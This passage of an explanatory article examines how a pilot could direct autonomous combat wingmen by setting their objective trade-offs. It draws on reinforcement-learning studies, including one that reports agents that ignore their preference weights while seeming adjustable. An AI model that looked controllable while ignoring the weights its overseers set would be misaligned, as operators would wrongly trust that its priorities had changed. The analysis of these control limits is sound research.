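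General Atomics' YFQ-42A had flown under similar control in February, but with the operator on the ground. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that the operator switched on the autonomy from a console and sent the jet mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. The software, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, connected to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common standard that should let the Air Force change the software without changing the jet.

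These flights are good evidence that one person can direct a CCA without steering it. But an order such as "attack the eastern group" leaves the aircraft's software to decide which direction to attack from, how much fuel to burn getting there, when to give up the chase if the group runs, and whether the order still stands if the lead gets into trouble halfway through. A poor objective in that software can therefore spoil a sensible order.

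The lead can shorten the gap by giving more detailed orders, but at some point the lead is flying two aircraft.

### Trade-offs as a setting

A pilot could also change the objective itself. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that take their trade-offs as an input. They wanted simulated characters that an instructor could adjust to suit a student. At each step, the simulation returns a list of events, e₁ to eₙ, and the agent's reward is

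r = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The weights w are also an input to the agent's neural network, along with its observations. Each training episode uses a new random set of weights, so the agent learns how to behave under many priorities. After training, a user can change the agent's behaviour by changing the weights.

In one experiment on risk, Källström and Heintz had an agent collect two items on an eight-by-eight grid, one in each upper corner, with a road full of moving cars between them. The agent could cross the road or take the long way round. Each item was worth 50 points, and they varied the other weights.

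| Setting | Each step | Each step on the road | Each collision | Behaviour they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | −20 | −50 | Go round |
| Always fast | −10 | −10 | −10 | Cross, even into a car if that saves a detour |
| Fast and safe | −5 | 0 | −50 | Cross and avoid the cars |
| Slow and safe | −1 | 0 | −50 | Cross only if the traffic is light |

They ran 10,000 episodes with each setting, and one trained agent took roughly the expected routes in all of them. With the first setting it never used the road.

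A weight on losing the aircraft would let a commander set how much risk an attritable CCA takes on each mission. Källström (2019) presented a version of this approach for simple air combat scenarios, comparing several fixed policies with a single tunable one. He concluded that agents can learn to prioritise among objectives but may need many simulations to find good policies.

Being able to adjust how much weight an agent gives each objective is useful only if its behavior changes as intended. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested this in three video games. They ran their adjustable agents with 30 sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and how well the agent did on it. A value of 1 means more weight always brings a better result, 0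 means the weight has no consistent effect, and a negative value means more weight tends to bring a worse result.

| Game | Objective | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team battle | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Team battle | Staying alive | 0.52 |
| Team battle | Destroying enemy towers | 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating other snakes' remains | −0.66 |

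In the team battle, two sides of five try to destroy each other's base, so destroying towers is the objective closest to a mission, but it was also the one that the weights controlled least. A pilot who raised a weight like that one would believe that the wingman now gave the mission higher priority, when its behavior had not changed. All three weights worked reasonably well in the third game, Tetris, where an agent also adapted quickly when the researchers changed its weights halfway through.

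The usual measures of quality don't detect when an agent ignores the weights. The most common one gives higher scores to agents that cover a wider range of good outcomes. In the team battle, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored 1.33 on this measure, and the adjustable agent scored 0.37. An air force that chose software by this measure would buy the agent it couldn't adjust.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also point out that weighted sums can't enforce a strict order of priority, and that some compromises are out of reach whatever the weights. Suppose a wingman can attack (1 for kills, 0 for the lead's safety), guard (0 and 1), or do some of each (0.4 and 0.4). If the weights are w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 0.4, while the better of attacking and guarding always scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights will therefore produce the compromise, even if it is exactly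 what the lead wants.

The same arithmetic means that turning some dials changes the wingman's behavior only at a threshold. In the earlier escort example, staying with the lead became the better choice once the lead was worth more than about 3.3 kills. Raising the lead's value from 1 to 3, or from 4 to 20, would therefore change nothing. Pilots would probably do better with a few tested settings, such as "escort" and "sweep", which the flight could agree on in the briefing.

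Källström and Heintz, in *Model-Based Actor-Critic for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions*, have since worked on agents that adapt efficiently when people's preferences change. That would help when a commander's priorities fall outside the range the designers trained for. It doesn't help with a concern the designers didn't think to measure, because there is no weight for it to adjust.

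### When no order comes

Every order has to reach the aircraft, and an enemy will try to jam the link. If the jamming works, the CCA has only its last order and whatever its designers told it to do when the link is lost. It could carry on, circle, or go home, and each is wrong on some missions. A CCA carrying a jammer exposes the strike aircraft behind it if it goes home. A CCA sent to fight may, if it carries on, attack a group the lead has just recognised as friendly. If the enemy learns that jamming sends CCAs home, it can remove the wingmen from a fight without firing at them.

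The lead's attention is limited too. Suppose each CCA needs a decision every 30 seconds and each decision takes the pilot five seconds. One CCA then takes up a sixth of the pilot's time, and four take up two-thirds. The requests are likely to come fastest in a fight, when the pilot has the least time to answer them. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 8,800 feet in those five seconds. A pilot who doesn't trust the wingman will spend still more time watching it. The ACE researchers put test pilots in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical responses, looking for clues to whether they trusted the AI.

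If an enemy shoots down the lead and the pilot ejects, the person who gives the orders can no longer give them. A human wingman would probably report the pilot's position and stay overhead for as long as the fuel and the enemy allowed, even if nobody had mentioned it in the briefing. A CCA would do so only if its designers had foreseen the situation or if its objective rewarded it.

Very little is public about those objectives. The accounts of the October and February flights don't cover what the software optimises, how it weighs losing its own aircraft against losing the lead's, or whether it learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning. It could consist mostly of hand-written rules. The Air Force may know the answers and have good reasons to keep them secret, but outsiders can't tell what a CCA would do if it lost contact with its lead during a fight.
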